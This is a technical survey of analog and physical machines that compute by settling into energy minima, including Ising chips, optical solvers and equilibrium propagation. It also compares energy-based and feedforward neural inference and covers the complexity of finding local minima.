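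Accuracy is the harder problem. The resistors hold only a few distinguishable values, for example 16, and a matrix with very unequal curvatures amplifies their errors. One remedy is iterative refinement, in which a digital processor computes the remaining shortfall b − Ax exactly, the crossbar solves for a correction, and the processor adds it to x. If each analog solution is off by 10%, six rounds reduce the error to about one part in a million. Every round requires converting from analog to digital and back, and Ulmann and colleagues note that in multilayer neural-network hardware such conversions can use more energy and chip area than the analog computation.

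### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The usual way to count these costs for a machine that sometimes fails is the time to solution. If one run takes a time τ and succeeds with probability p, reaching the answer at least once with 99% probability takes

τ · ln(0.01)/ln(1 − p).

The energy to solution is the time to solution multiplied by the power. *Metrics for spin-based computing* (2025) warns that Ising machines with more than 10 to 100 spins often get stuck in suboptimal states, and recommends measuring the time to reach a stated percentage of the best solution.

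In the optical computer of Kalinin and colleagues, the brightness of 16 tiny lamps represents the state. The light passes through a modulator that stores the matrix, detectors add it up, and analog electronics apply the nonlinear function and feed the result back to the lamps. Each loop takes about 20 nanoseconds. The machine minimises a quadratic objective F whose variables may be binary or continuous. Apart from momentum and a changing gain, each loop moves the internal signal along −∇F. The gain falls to zero by about a third of the way through a run, and only then does the update rule stay fixed.

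Two silicon chips also solve optimisation problems electrically. In *Influence maximization under the linear threshold model on a CMOS Ising solver*, Zeng, Ramprasath and colleagues (2025) used COBI, a chip whose spins are the phases of 46 ring oscillators, to choose the two members of a network who can influence the most others. Salim and colleagues solved random 64-spin problems on their capacitor chip.

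| | Optical computer (Kalinin and colleagues) | Oscillator chip (Zeng and colleagues) | Capacitor chip (Salim and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variables in hardware | 16 | 46 | 64 |
| Largest task on the hardware | 64 variables, split into blocks | networks of 200 nodes, split into parts | 64 variables |
| Solution quality | 16 variables: the optimum if all are binary, at least 95% of it if some are continuous | the optimum at least once in 100 runs, on 86% to 100% of the problems in each set | within 1% of the best-known energy |
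| One run | 30 µs | 164 µs, or about 400 µs with its software | 3 µs |
| Time to solution | fewer than 1,000 samples | mean 0.12 to 2.1 s | median 0.72 ms |
| Energy to solution | only a projection for a larger machine | mean 3 to 50 mJ, chip only | 23 µJ, chip only |
| Digital baseline | none timed against the hardware | Gurobi: mean 0.03 to 0.35 s, 0.7 to 7 J | none timed |

The problems run on the optical computer are small enough to solve by checking every combination. Sixteen binary variables have 65,536 combinations, which an ordinary processor can check with about a million additions in roughly a millisecond. If each optical sample is a separate 30-microsecond run, a thousand samples take 30 milliseconds.

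The machine handles larger tasks in blocks of seven variables. In seven rounds, it found the best way to settle 46 transactions among 37 parties. Reconstructing one line of a test image, a 64-variable problem, took 30 to 40 rounds of 1,000 to 1,500 loops each, for a total of about a millisecond in the loop. Each round also needs new matrix entries in the light modulator, which refreshes far more slowly than the loop runs.

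The large speed-ups come from a digital simulation of the machine, which Kalinin and colleagues ran on a graphics processor and compared with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program that was limited to eight processor cores. The simulation was up to a thousand times as fast on all but two of the benchmark problems, and it could not solve one of those two. On another problem it found a new best solution in about 40 seconds, and Gurobi took about 54,000 seconds to match it. These results are evidence that the update rule is a good algorithm, which anyone with a graphics processor can use, but they do not measure the performance of the optical hardware.

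The energy figure is an estimate for a machine that has not been built. In the supplement, Kalinin and colleagues assume 100 million weights spread over 50 modules. They estimate that the amplifiers behind the detectors would use 660 watts and the lamps 147, which gives about 500 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with 4.5 trillion for a leading graphics processor. The estimate assumes signals at 2 gigahertz, but the present lamps reach only 200 megahertz at their normal current. If the estimate is ten times too high, the machine would still be about ten times as efficient as the graphics processor, but only on tasks that suit it.

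The test of the oscillator chip is the most informative of the three, because Zeng and colleagues also timed good software on the same problems. The chip was much faster than qbsolv, a program that splits problems up in a similar way and took 1.7 to 32 seconds on average. But Gurobi was faster on average than the chip on all five sets of problems, by factors of 1.1 to 11, and Zeng and colleagues used its optimal answers to check the chip's. They caution that the comparison may be unfair because Gurobi is a highly optimised product.

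Zeng and colleagues argue for the chip on the grounds that it uses about 75 to 700 times less energy than Gurobi. They compare the chip's 24 milliwatts with 20 watts for a processor. But the chip needs a host computer to cut each network into parts of about ten nodes, convert every part into weights that the chip can hold, and check the answers. They leave the software conversion of the weights out of both time and energy, and plan to move it into hardware. If a 20-watt host stayed on throughout, the whole system would use more energy than Gurobi on every set because it takes longer, so any real saving depends on hardware that they have not yet built.

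The capacitor chip needs the most runs to reach a solution. Its median time to solution is 0.72 milliseconds at 3 microseconds per run, or about 240 runs, so only about 2% of runs succeed on the median problem. This time includes settling but not loading the problem or reading the answer. Salim and colleagues compare the chip with a 59-spin oscillator chip, which has a time to solution of up to 15 milliseconds. They took their reference energies from a software search without reporting how long it ran, so their results show progress among Ising chips but no advantage over a digital computer. The chip does seem to lower its energy as designed. Left undisturbed, it succeeded about as often as a simulation of pure descent. Periodically switching off some of the connections, which lets the energy rise for a while, raised the success rate by a factor of more than 1.7.

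Measurements of circuits that run a proximal flow are harder to find. The closest are the crossbar circuits that Ulmann and colleagues describe for least-squares problems with non-negative unknowns. These problems are the sparse-coding task with the penalty weight λ set to zero. The optical computer's image reconstruction is also a sparse problem, but it uses binary variables to count the nonzero entries instead of a proximal operator.

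The number of spins varies widely between machines and is a poor guide to performance. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A monolithically integrated optical Ising machine*, put four on a single optical chip, while *Spatially multiplexed opto-electronic Ising machine with single-shot parallel readout of 100,000 spins* (2026) reports a machine that reads out 100,000 at once. Graber and Hofmann (2024), in *An integrated coupled oscillator network to solve optimization problems*, built a chip with 1,440 oscillators that finishes a run in 950 nanoseconds at 319 microwatts per oscillator, or about 0.4 microjoules per run. Problems larger than the hardware have to be split, as in the optical and oscillator tests. The University of Minnesota's *Coupled-oscillator-based Ising chip COBI proves significantly superior in key benchmarking tests* identifies how to distribute a problem across several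 chips as the key open question for larger machines. The energy argument applies to each part while the rest stays fixed, so a split problem can settle in a state where changing any one part would not lower the energy but changing two together would.

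## Settling compared with feedforward inference

The oscillator chip's strongest competitor was another optimisation program. In machine learning, the usual alternative to settling is a feedforward network, which passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers and never returns to an earlier one.

| | Feedforward network | System that settles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it stores | Separate weights for each layer | One energy or update rule, reused at every step |
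| Work per answer | One pass, the same for every input | One evaluation or more per step, for as many steps as the input needs |
| Memory in use | The current layer | The current state |
| Memory in training | The activities of every layer | The resting state alone, if training uses the gradient formulas below |
| Latency | Fixed | Depends on the start and on the slowest direction |
| Extra time | Does not change the answer | Brings the state closer to rest, which helps only if the resting state is right |
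| Unfamiliar input | The same formula, with no sign of trouble | Possibly slow or wrong, but a slope that stays large is a warning |

### The forward pass as an energy minimum

In a feedforward network, layer l has the activities x_l = f(W_l x_(l−1)), where W_l holds the weights and f is the response function of the units. The same computation has an energy,

E = ½ Σ_l ‖x_l − f(W_l x_(l−1))‖²,

in which the input x₀ is fixed and every other layer is free. The forward pass makes every term zero, so it is a global minimum. It is also the only critical point. The last layer appears only in the last term, so a zero slope there makes that term zero. The layer before it then has only its own term left, and the argument runs back to the first layer. This is the sum-of-squares encoding of the layer equations, without the false answers that the encoding can have for other equations.

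Settling on this energy therefore gives the same answer as the forward pass but takes longer. For a network with one unit per layer, f as the identity, input 1, and weights 2 and 3, the forward pass takes two multiplications and gives (2, 6). The energy is ½(x₁ − 2)² + ½(x₂ − 3x₁)², with curvatures 10.9 and 0.09, so gradient descent with the best constant step needs about 410 steps to cut the distance to (2, 6) by a factor of 1,000. A third layer with weight 3 lowers the smallest curvature to 0.01. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (Innocenti, 2025) shows that the curvatures also become more unequal as networks get wider and, above all, deeper.

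Relaxation can be much faster if it follows the direction of the layers. Scurria (2026), in *Backpropagation as Physical Relaxation*, lets each layer move towards the value that the previous layer implies, ẋ_l = f(W_l x_(l−1)) − x_l. With Euler steps of length 1, this flow is the ordinary forward pass. Layer l is correct after l steps, so the whole network is correct after as many steps as it has layers. Because each layer influences only later layers, the flow's Jacobian is not symmetric, so this is not the gradient flow of any energy. It can also raise the E above. From (0, 0) in the example, E falls from 2 to 1.78, rises to 2.74 and then goes to zero.

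Settling differs from feedforward inference when a unit other than the input is fixed. If the output x₂ is fixed at 9, the hidden unit settles at 2.9, a compromise between the 2 that the input implies and the 3 that would produce an output of 9. This leaves mismatches of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.3 in the second. If the output is instead fixed at 6 and the input is free, the input settles at 1, so the same weights can be used to infer the input from the output.

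Predictive coding, a learning method from neuroscience, uses the first of these arrangements. It fixes the output at the desired value, lets the hidden activities settle, and then changes each weight to reduce the mismatch next to it. Backpropagation, the standard training method, instead applies the chain rule backwards from the output error. In the example, its errors are 9 and 3, ten times the settled mismatches, and the squared-error loss is 4.5, ten times the settled energy of 0.45. Innocenti derives this kind of rescaling for fully connected networks. The factor depends on the weights, so the two methods change the weights in different proportions. Innocenti also found a way to set up the weights that allowed stable training of networks with more than 100 layers, but only on simple classification tasks.

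### Fixed points without an energy

Feedback is the other case in which settling helps. If two units each depend on the other, no order of evaluation gives their values in one pass. Deep equilibrium models, also known as implicit models, use this kind of feedback. Their output for an input u is the state x that satisfies x = G(x, u), where G is a trained layer. A solver can find x by applying G repeatedly or by using a faster root-finding method.

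Repeatedly applying the update rule G leads to a single fixed point from every starting state if G is a contraction in the state x, meaning that it brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor. This doesn't require an energy function. For example, a rule that rotates the state by 90 degrees and halves its length is a contraction, although no gradient flow rotates in this way.

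Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Expressive Power of Implicit Models*, use the function 1/u to show what iteration can add. The function is hard for a feedforward network to approximate, because it becomes arbitrarily steep near zero. But 1/u is also the solution of ux = 1, and the rule

G(x, u) = x − η(ux − 1)

has no steep part. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηu. Starting from x = 0 with η = ½, the number of steps grows as the target gets steeper:

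| Input u | Answer 1/u | Steps to come within 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 919 |

The slope of the computed function is at most 11 after ten steps and at most about 1,240 after a hundred. With more iterations, the same small rule can therefore represent a steeper function, whereas a feedforward network would need more weights.

Liu and colleagues prove that this holds for a large class of functions. On a bounded set of inputs, every locally Lipschitz function (one whose slope is bounded near each input, though perhaps not overall) is the fixed point of some simple rule. A rule G is simple if it is a contraction in x for each input u, and its slope in u is bounded for each x and grows at most linearly with the size of x. Conversely, the fixed points of such rules are always locally Lipschitz. The theorem guarantees that a suitable rule exists, but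 not that training finds it, and for some inputs the contraction can be so weak that settling takes a very long time. In their tests on image reconstruction, scientific computing, operations research and language-model reasoning, accuracy improved with more iterations and then levelled off.

*Implicit Language Models are RNNs* (2025) compares the language models Mamba2 and Llama with versions that iterate to a fixed point. The iterated models reached their fixed points to within a relative error of 0.05, in fewer than 96 steps for Mamba2 and 128 for Llama. When the text was longer than in training, they had lower perplexity than the originals, where perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word. The iterated models also need more computation.

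### Imitating a solver in a few layers

A designer can also keep the form of a solver but fix the number of steps. Each step becomes a layer, and training sets the layers' parameters so that the last layer's output is close to the solution.

The 2×2 matrix A of the opening example, with curvatures 1 and 3, needs only two such layers. Each computes x + h(b − Ax), with h = 1 in the first layer and h = ⅓ in the second. A layer multiplies the error along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − hλ, so the first layer removes the error along the direction of curvature 1 and the second removes it along the direction of curvature 3. The network therefore gives the exact answer for every b. The first layer also doubles the error along (1, 1), the direction of curvature 3, so the energy can rise, and stopping after one layer can give a poor answer.

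The two layers are fast only on familiar problems. For the matrix [[3,1],[1,3]], with curvatures 2 and 4, and b = (4, 4), the answer is again (1, 1). The first layer moves the state from the origin to (4, 4) and the second moves it back, so running them again repeats the cycle. Gradient descent with a constant step of ⅓ takes longer on the original matrix, but every step removes at least a third of the error on either matrix.

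Transformers have a similar structure. Their attention step computes a weighted average of vectors from earlier positions in the text. Let g be the current vector and k_B the vector at position B. The function −log Σ_B exp(k_B·g) has the gradient −Σ_B w_B k_B, where the weights w_B are positive, add up to 1 and grow with the match k_B·g. Attention of this kind is therefore a gradient descent step on this function. *NRGPT* (2025) builds a language model on this principle, in which inference descends an energy over the words. According to *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (2026), NRGPT's update is close to a transformer layer that uses the same weights at every iteration.

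*Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) starts from existing transformer layers and rewrites them as energy-based updates, provided that they share certain weights. An ordinary transformer has different weights in every layer, so even if each layer lowers its own energy, no single energy has to fall from the first layer to the last, and repeating the layers need not improve the answer.

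### The energy and the outer loss

When training shapes the energy, the energy and the outer loss are separate functions. The state x descends the energy E(x, θ), where θ stands for the trainable parameters, until it rests at x*(θ). The outer loss L(x) measures how good this resting state is, and training changes θ to lower J(θ) = L(x*(θ)). *Beyond backpropagation* (Zucchet and Sacramento, 2022) treats this as bilevel optimisation, a minimisation problem that contains another one. Von Stackelberg introduced bilevel optimisation in the 1930s for games with a leader and a follower.

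Training has to do more than lower the energy at the right answer. With E = ½c(x − a)², it could reduce the energy at any target to zero by setting c = 0, but the energy would then be zero everywhere and no state would move. The outer loss prevents this because it depends on where the state comes to rest.

To get the gradient of J, one has to know how the resting state moves when θ changes. At rest ∇ₓE(x*(θ), θ) = 0, and this remains true as θ varies. Differentiating the condition gives

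H·(dx*/dθ) + ∂²E/∂θ∂x = 0,

where H is the Hessian of E in x. Solving for dx*/dθ and applying the chain rule gives the training gradient

dJ/dθ = −∇L(x*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∂²E/∂θ∂x.

Training by implicit differentiation needs only the resting state, so the computer can discard the trajectory. Backpropagation through the trajectory would have to store every step.

Computing the gradient requires solving Hλ = ∇L(x*) for only one vector λ, whatever the number of parameters. This avoids inverting H, which often takes too much computation. At a nondegenerate minimum, the flow λ̇ = ∇L(x*) − Hλ settles to this λ, like the linear system at the start. Recurrent backpropagation, a method from the late 1980s, obtains its gradients in this way. Implicit differentiation also works for deep equilibrium models, with the matrix I − ∂G/∂x in place of H.

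For example, take one variable x and the energy E = ¼x⁴ + ½x² − θx. The state settles where x³ + x = θ, so θ = 2 gives x* = 1. At this point the Hessian is 3x² + 1 = 4 and the mixed derivative is −1, so x* rises at a rate of ¼ per unit of θ. If the target is 1.5 and the loss is L = ½(x − 1.5)², the slope of L at x* is −0.5. The gradient of the loss with respect to θ is then −0.5 × ¼ = −0.125, so training should increase θ.

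The formula requires an invertible Hessian at the resting state. Zucchet and Sacramento show how it can fail with the energy x⁴ − θx². For negative θ, the only minimum is x = 0. For positive θ, this point becomes a maximum and two minima appear at ±√(θ/2). The Hessian is zero at θ = 0, where the solution splits. The positive minimum moves by 3.5 per unit of θ at θ = 0.01, and by 35 at θ = 0.0001.

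### Equilibrium propagation

Equilibrium propagation uses a second settling run instead of solving the linear system. In the free phase, the system settles to x* under E. In the nudged phase, it settles to a nearby state x^β under E + βL, where the term βL, with a small β > 0, pulls the output towards the target. Scellier developed the use of this method in physical networks.

A short argument connects the two states to the training gradient. Let G(θ, β) now stand for the value of E + βL at its resting state x^β. A small change in θ or β also moves x^β, but to first order this movement does not affect G, because the slope in x is zero at rest. So the derivative of G with respect to β is L(x^β), and its derivative with respect to θ is ∂E/∂θ at x^β. Second derivatives do not depend on the order of differentiation, which gives

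d/dθ L(x^β) = d/dβ [∂E/∂θ(x^β, θ)].

At β = 0 the left-hand side is the training gradient, so

dJ/dθ = lim(β→0) (1/β)[∂E/∂θ(x^β, θ) − ∂E/∂θ(x*, θ)].

In a Hopfield network, the derivative of E with respect to a weight is minus the product of the two neurons' outputs. Each connection can therefore compute its own update by comparing that product in the two phases.

In the one-variable example ∂E/∂θ = −x, so the estimate is (x* − x^β)/β. The exact value is −0.125.

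| Nudge β | Nudged state | Estimated gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0945 | −0.0945 |
| 0.1 | 1.0121 | −0.1209 |
| 0.01 | 1.0012 | −0.1246 |
| +0.1 and −0.1, compared with each other | 1.0121 and 0.9871 | −0.1252 |

A smaller nudge gives a better estimate, but the change it causes in the state is harder to measure. If a device reads each state with an error of up to 0.0001, that error can put the estimate off by 16% at β = 0.01 and by 1.6% at β = 0.1. Nudging in both directions is a good compromise, because it cancels the largest part of the error caused by the nudge's size.

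*Agnostic Physics-Driven Deep Learning* (Scellier, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) shows that the estimate from a finite nudge is also the exact gradient of a slightly different loss. Integrating the identity above over the nudge shows that this loss is the average of L(x^β′) for β′ between 0 and β. For a positive nudge, it never exceeds the true loss, because a stronger nudge brings the state closer to the target. Training with a negative nudge instead lowers an upper bound on the true loss.

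Scellier and colleagues' variant of the method does not require the user to know the energy function. The parameters can move during the nudged phase, but adjustable controls hold them near their old values, and they shift by about one step of gradient descent. For any strength of nudge, this step cannot increase the modified loss on the current example, so that loss is a Lyapunov function for learning. They note that simulating the procedure on a computer is inefficient, because the computer would use gradient descent to imitate a physical system that is meant to perform gradient descent.

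The limit formula has several assumptions:

- The dynamics must have an energy in which influences run both ways. A feedforward network has one-way influences, so the method does not apply to it directly.
- The system must come to rest in both phases, and the Hessian at the free resting state must be invertible.
- The nudge must be weak enough that the state stays near the same minimum.
- The device must be able to add βL to its energy.

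### Training physical networks

A network of resistors settles to the currents that Kirchhoff's laws require, and these currents minimise the heat it produces. In *How to Train Your Resistive Network* (Lin, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the two-phase rule changes each resistance in proportion to the difference between its squared currents in the free and nudged phases. Lin and colleagues also derive an exact rule that avoids the nudge. Because a network of plain resistors is linear, a second experiment, in which the error enters as a current instead of a voltage, provides the remaining factor in the gradient.

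In simulations on a small dataset of breast tumours, with the 30 measurements per tumour reduced to three, both rules reached 90% accuracy, but training with the two-phase rule was less stable. A linear circuit can only represent linear functions of its input, so the test shows that the gradients are usable but not what such hardware could do on harder tasks.

*Lock-in EP* (Tammali and Olin-Ammentorp, 2026) adapts the method to coupled oscillators whose phases carry the signals. Instead of settling twice, the network receives a nudge whose strength varies as a cosine. Each oscillator's phase then wobbles at the same frequency, and the size of the wobble gives the local gradient. The nudge must vary slowly compared with settling. For a state that settles at the rate κ, a nudge at frequency ω recovers a fraction 1/(1 + (ω/κ)²) of the gradient, which is 99% for ω = κ/10 but only half for ω =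 κ. Tammali and Olin-Ammentorp think the method is mainly useful for repairing networks whose parameters have drifted or stuck. It restored performance after moderate damage, but they have validated it only on shallow networks.

Scurria's relaxation avoids the need for two-way influences by giving every unit a second variable s. The activities x follow the one-way flow described earlier, while s follows

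ṡ = WᵀDs − s + ∇L(x),

where W holds all the weights and D the slopes of the units' responses. At rest, s contains the derivatives that backpropagation computes. With steps of length 1, a network of L layers reaches the exact result in 2L steps. For the two-layer chain with the target 9, starting from zero, the states are:

| Step | x₁, x₂ | s₁, s₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2, 0 | 0, −9 |
| 2 | 2, 6 | −27, −9 |
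| 3 | 2, 6 | −27, −3 |
| 4 | 2, 6 | −9, −3 |

Scurria defines an energy for the doubled system, but half of the variables descend it and the other half ascend it, as in the excitatory-inhibitory networks described earlier. The system is stable instead because its layers connect in only one direction. A physical version would also need connections that carry s backwards through the same weights, which hardware designers find the hardest part of backpropagation to build.

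### Energy-Based Transformers against feedforward transformers

*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of the two kinds of inference. Its model assigns a single number, the energy, to a text paired with a candidate for the next word. The model starts from a random candidate and improves it by gradient descent on this energy. The outer loss compares the final candidate with the actual next word. The baseline, Transformer++, is a standard feedforward transformer of the same size that predicts the next word in one pass.

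The model does not settle fully. Training uses two or three descent steps because longer runs were unstable. It also backpropagates through these steps instead of using the implicit formula, so it needs second derivatives of the energy. Gladstone and colleagues estimate that each descent step takes 3.33 times as much compute as a training pass of the baseline, so two steps take 6.66 times as much.

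The language models in the comparison had 6 million to 396 million parameters. As the amount of training text grew, the energy-based models improved up to 35% faster than the baseline. As computation or parameter count grew, they improved only slightly faster. A model that improves faster can still perform worse at a given amount of computation, and the prediction that energy-based models would outperform the baseline at the size of current language models relies on extending the trend about a thousandfold.

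Performance on unfamiliar text is a more direct test. The two models had about 6 million parameters and the same training set-up. The figures are perplexities, so lower is better.

| Text | Transformer++ | Energy-Based Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same kind as in training | 31.4 | 33.4 |
| School maths problems | 49.6 | 43.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 52.3 | 53.1 |
| Elementary maths questions | 79.8 | 72.6 |
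| Bracket matching | 131.5 | 125.3 |

The energy-based model was worse on familiar text but better on three of the four unfamiliar kinds, by 5% to 13%. Taking more descent steps and keeping the lowest-energy candidate from several random starts improved its perplexity by up to 29%, with larger gains on text further from the training data.

The baseline gained nothing from extra time, since a second pass would repeat the first. The 29% figure therefore compares a model that used more computation with one that could not. A feedforward language model can use extra time by writing out intermediate steps, but Gladstone and colleagues found that models this small did not benefit from it. An equal test would give the feedforward model the same computation in another form, such as more parameters or longer training. The closest they came to this was measuring improvement against training computation,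 where the settling model's advantage was slight.

Extra steps help only if the energy function has been trained to support them. On the bracket task, using more steps and more starting points together improved perplexity by 18.7%, but the improvement shrank to 0.2% when training always used the same step length. Early in training, choosing the lowest-energy candidate from ten sometimes gave a worse result than choosing from two, probably because some bad candidates had low energy. This became rarer as training went on.

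A second weakness appears when one input has many correct answers. In a small experiment on generating images from captions, the images were often blurred. Gladstone and colleagues attribute this to training that makes the energy bowl-shaped around each correct image. When hundreds of images have almost the same caption, the bowls merge, and the lowest point lies near the average of those images.

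### Later models that settle

*Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) addresses both the short runs and the merging bowls. Its model descends an energy over a hidden state and reads the answer from that state. Training divides a long descent into segments and backpropagates only through the last steps of each. An additional loss trains the state to settle when its answer is correct and to keep moving when it is wrong. The model can then stop as soon as the slope is small.

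Chen and colleagues' model, with 1.8 million parameters, solved 99.4% of 422,786 very hard Sudoku puzzles in one attempt and 99.9% when it kept the lowest-energy result of five. The baselines were looped models, which apply a learned block repeatedly without an energy. The best of them, with 5 to 7 million parameters, solved 97.9% in one attempt. Another, called EqR, needed 128 attempts per puzzle to reach 99.8%. Chen and colleagues report that their model needs up to 345 times less computation than EqR for comparable accuracy. If this refers to their plotted runs with eight attempts, making fewer attempts accounts for a factor of 16 and stopping early for about 11, leaving a factor of only about two for everything else.

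They also tested the role of the energy by replacing the descent with a learned update and keeping the rest of the design. Single-attempt accuracy fell from 99.0% to 60.1%. A larger looped model with its own training method reaches 87.4%, so part of the drop probably comes from using the update in a design made for descent. Removing the loss that ties resting states to correctness had a larger effect, lowering accuracy to 45.3%.

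To handle problems with several correct answers, Chen and colleagues run more than one descent per problem during training and match each selected descent to its closest solution. They tested the model on placing ten queens on a 10×10 chessboard so that none attacks another, with some queens already in place. In 20 attempts per board, the model found 92.0% of the distinct solutions it could be expected to find, compared with 57.5% for the best earlier looped model.

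The model's advantage nearly disappeared on a set of hard mazes, where it solved 87.4% and a looped baseline solved 86.7%. Both results vary by 1.1 points between training runs. Chen and colleagues attribute the small gain partly to the training set, which contained only 1,000 mazes, whereas the Sudoku training set had been expanded to about a million boards with variations of the puzzles.

According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), an earlier energy-based model, IRED, adjusts the number of settling steps to the difficulty of each problem, which allows it to solve harder Sudoku puzzles and find paths in larger graphs than those it was trained on. These tasks have a definite correct answer, so a low energy can come close to meaning that the problem is solved. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the approach extends to language. Their Sudoku baselines are all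 looped models, so the tests do not show how a plain feedforward network would do with the same training computation.

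## Local minima, hard problems and noise

Chen and colleagues' Sudoku model does better when it runs several descents and keeps the result with the lowest energy, because a single descent can end in a poor minimum. As the energy falls, the state moves down within the basin where it started, and the Lyapunov property does not show whether another basin is deeper. Some energies have minima that are all equally low, so it does not matter which one the state reaches. For general energies, no known fast method can find the lowest minimum or achieve some goals that sound easier.

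### Energies without bad minima

Every local minimum of a convex energy is global. Suppose x is a local minimum and some state z has lower energy. The graph of E never rises above the straight segment joining its points at x and z, so every state on the line from x to z, except x itself, has energy below E(x). Some of these states are arbitrarily close to x, so x cannot be a local minimum. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, as noted earlier, also excludes local minima that are not global.

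Convex energies also take little computation to minimise. Fearnley, Goldberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Complexity of Computing KKT Solutions of Quadratic Programs*, note that many algorithms for these problems reach an error of ε in time proportional to log(1/ε), so each further digit of accuracy adds about the same running time.

A system can settle slowly even when its energy has no bad minima. An example is the energy E = ½(1 − w₁w₂…w_k)², whose global minima are the states where the product of the k weights is 1. Its only other critical points are the states where at least two weights are zero, and these are not minima because a small push can make the product positive and lower the energy. But if every weight starts at ½, each grows at the rate w^(k−1)(1 − w^k), which is tiny at first when k is large. Approaching a minimum takes about 14,600 time units for k = 20 and about 7 billion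 for k = 40.

### Checking and finding a minimum

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every yes/no question whose "yes" answers a computer can check in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

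Finding the global minimum is NP-hard even for simple energies, such as that of Max-Cut or a quadratic energy with linear constraints and one direction of negative curvature. In *On the Computational Complexity of Binary and Analog Symmetric Hopfield Nets*, Šíma and colleagues proved that finding the lowest energy of a Hopfield network with continuous outputs is also NP-hard. They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that approximates the lowest energy of networks with two-valued units.

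Even recognising a local minimum can be hard. Murty and Kabadi (1987), in *Some NP-complete problems in quadratic and nonlinear programming*, showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether the origin is a local minimum of a quadratic form xᵀDx when the coordinates of x may not be negative. Replacing each coordinate by a square removes the constraint and turns the quadratic into a polynomial of degree four. Ahmadi and Zhang (2020), in *Complexity Aspects of Local Minima and Related Notions*, showed that checking a proposed local minimum takes polynomial time for polynomials of degree three or less. From degree four onwards the check is NP-hard, even if all the coefficients are small.

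A construction that Ahmadi and Zhang use shows why. Take a graph and a number r, and ask whether the graph contains r nodes with no edges among them. Give each node i a variable xᵢ, and let

E = Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ xᵢ²xⱼ²,

where Mᵢⱼ is r − 1.5 if i = j or if an edge joins i and j, and −1 otherwise. For three nodes in a row, a–b–c, and r = 2, this gives

E = ½(a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴) + a²b² + b²c² − 2a²c².

The energy rises from the origin along each axis, but it falls as −t⁴ when a and c both grow to t, because no edge joins those two nodes. In general, the origin is a local minimum exactly when the graph has no set of r nodes without an edge between any two of them. With 100 nodes and r = 30, the energy rises along every displacement that involves fewer than 30 variables, and there are about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to choose 30 of the 100. The Hessian can't show whether the origin is a local minimum, because it is zero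 there.

Deciding whether a critical point is a local minimum is NP-hard for polynomial energies of degree four. Absil and Kurdyka proved that the stable equilibria of an analytic gradient flow are the local minima of its energy, so deciding whether a given equilibrium is stable is also NP-hard for these energies. The hardness comes from degenerate critical points. When the Hessian at a critical point is positive definite, the point can be quickly certified as a local minimum.

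A search might still find some other minimum that is easy to certify. In 1992 Pardalos and Vavasis asked whether a polynomial-time algorithm can do this for a quadratic energy on a bounded region with flat walls. Ahmadi and Zhang proved in *On the Complexity of Finding a Local Minimizer of a Quadratic* (2020) that none can unless P = NP, even if it only has to find a point within a distance of cⁿ of a local minimum, for any constant c and n variables. They use the same matrix M, with the coordinates kept non-negative and their sum kept below a very large bound. If the graph has no set of r unconnected nodes, the origin is the only local minimum. Otherwise every local minimum lies on the distant wall where the sum reaches its bound. An algorithm that located a local minimum even roughly would therefore determine whether the graph has such a set.

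The theorem of Lee and colleagues, that gradient descent almost always avoids strict saddles, does not conflict with this, because it does not bound how long the descent takes and does not cover degenerate critical points such as the origin in these examples. The degree of the energy also matters. Ahmadi and Zhang show that a computer can search for a local minimum of a cubic polynomial by solving a modest number of convex problems, although deciding whether a cubic has any critical point is NP-hard.

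### Finding a place to stop

In a bounded region, a flow can stop at any Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point, where the slope is zero or the boundary blocks every downhill move, even if that point is not a local minimum. A KKT point always exists and is easy to check. Search problems with these two properties cannot be NP-hard unless NP = co-NP, which most researchers doubt, so their difficulty has to be measured with other complexity classes.

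Two classes on that scale, PLS and PPAD, contain problems that must have solutions. In PLS ("polynomial local search"), a solution must exist because some quantity cannot fall for ever through a finite set of states. The class comes from *How Easy Is Local Search?* (Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 1988). In PPAD, a solution must exist because a continuous map of a bounded convex region into itself has a fixed point. The problem of finding a point where gradient descent stops is in both classes, because such a point is a fixed point of the update and a place where the energy no longer falls.

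Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, proved that finding a point where gradient descent stops is complete for the intersection of PLS and PPAD, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in both classes. This holds even for two variables in the unit square. They also proved that the intersection equals CLS ("continuous local search"), which researchers had believed to be smaller. A fast algorithm for the intersection could take one instance of a PLS problem and one of a PPAD problem and quickly solve at least one of them.

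The theorem's hardness result applies only when the required error shrinks exponentially with the length of the input. Gradient descent with step size 1/Λ, where Λ bounds the curvature, lowers the energy by at least ‖∇E‖²/(2Λ) at every step, so the slope ‖∇E‖ must drop below ε within 2Λ(E₀ − E_min)/ε² steps. If Λ and the available energy drop E₀ − E_min are both 1, reaching a slope of 0.01 takes at most 20,000 steps. For a slope of 2⁻⁴⁰, about 10⁻¹², the bound is about 2 × 10²⁴ steps.

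Their functions were given as arbitrary circuits, which left open whether ordinary energies are as hard. Fearnley, Goldberg and colleagues (2023) showed that finding an exact KKT point is CLS-complete even for quadratic energies in the box [0,1]ⁿ. In the newest result, from November 2026, Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Ioannidis show in *The Complexity of KKT Points of Quadratic Programs with Polynomially-Bounded Coefficients* that small whole-number coefficients do not make the problem easier unless the energy also lacks squared terms.

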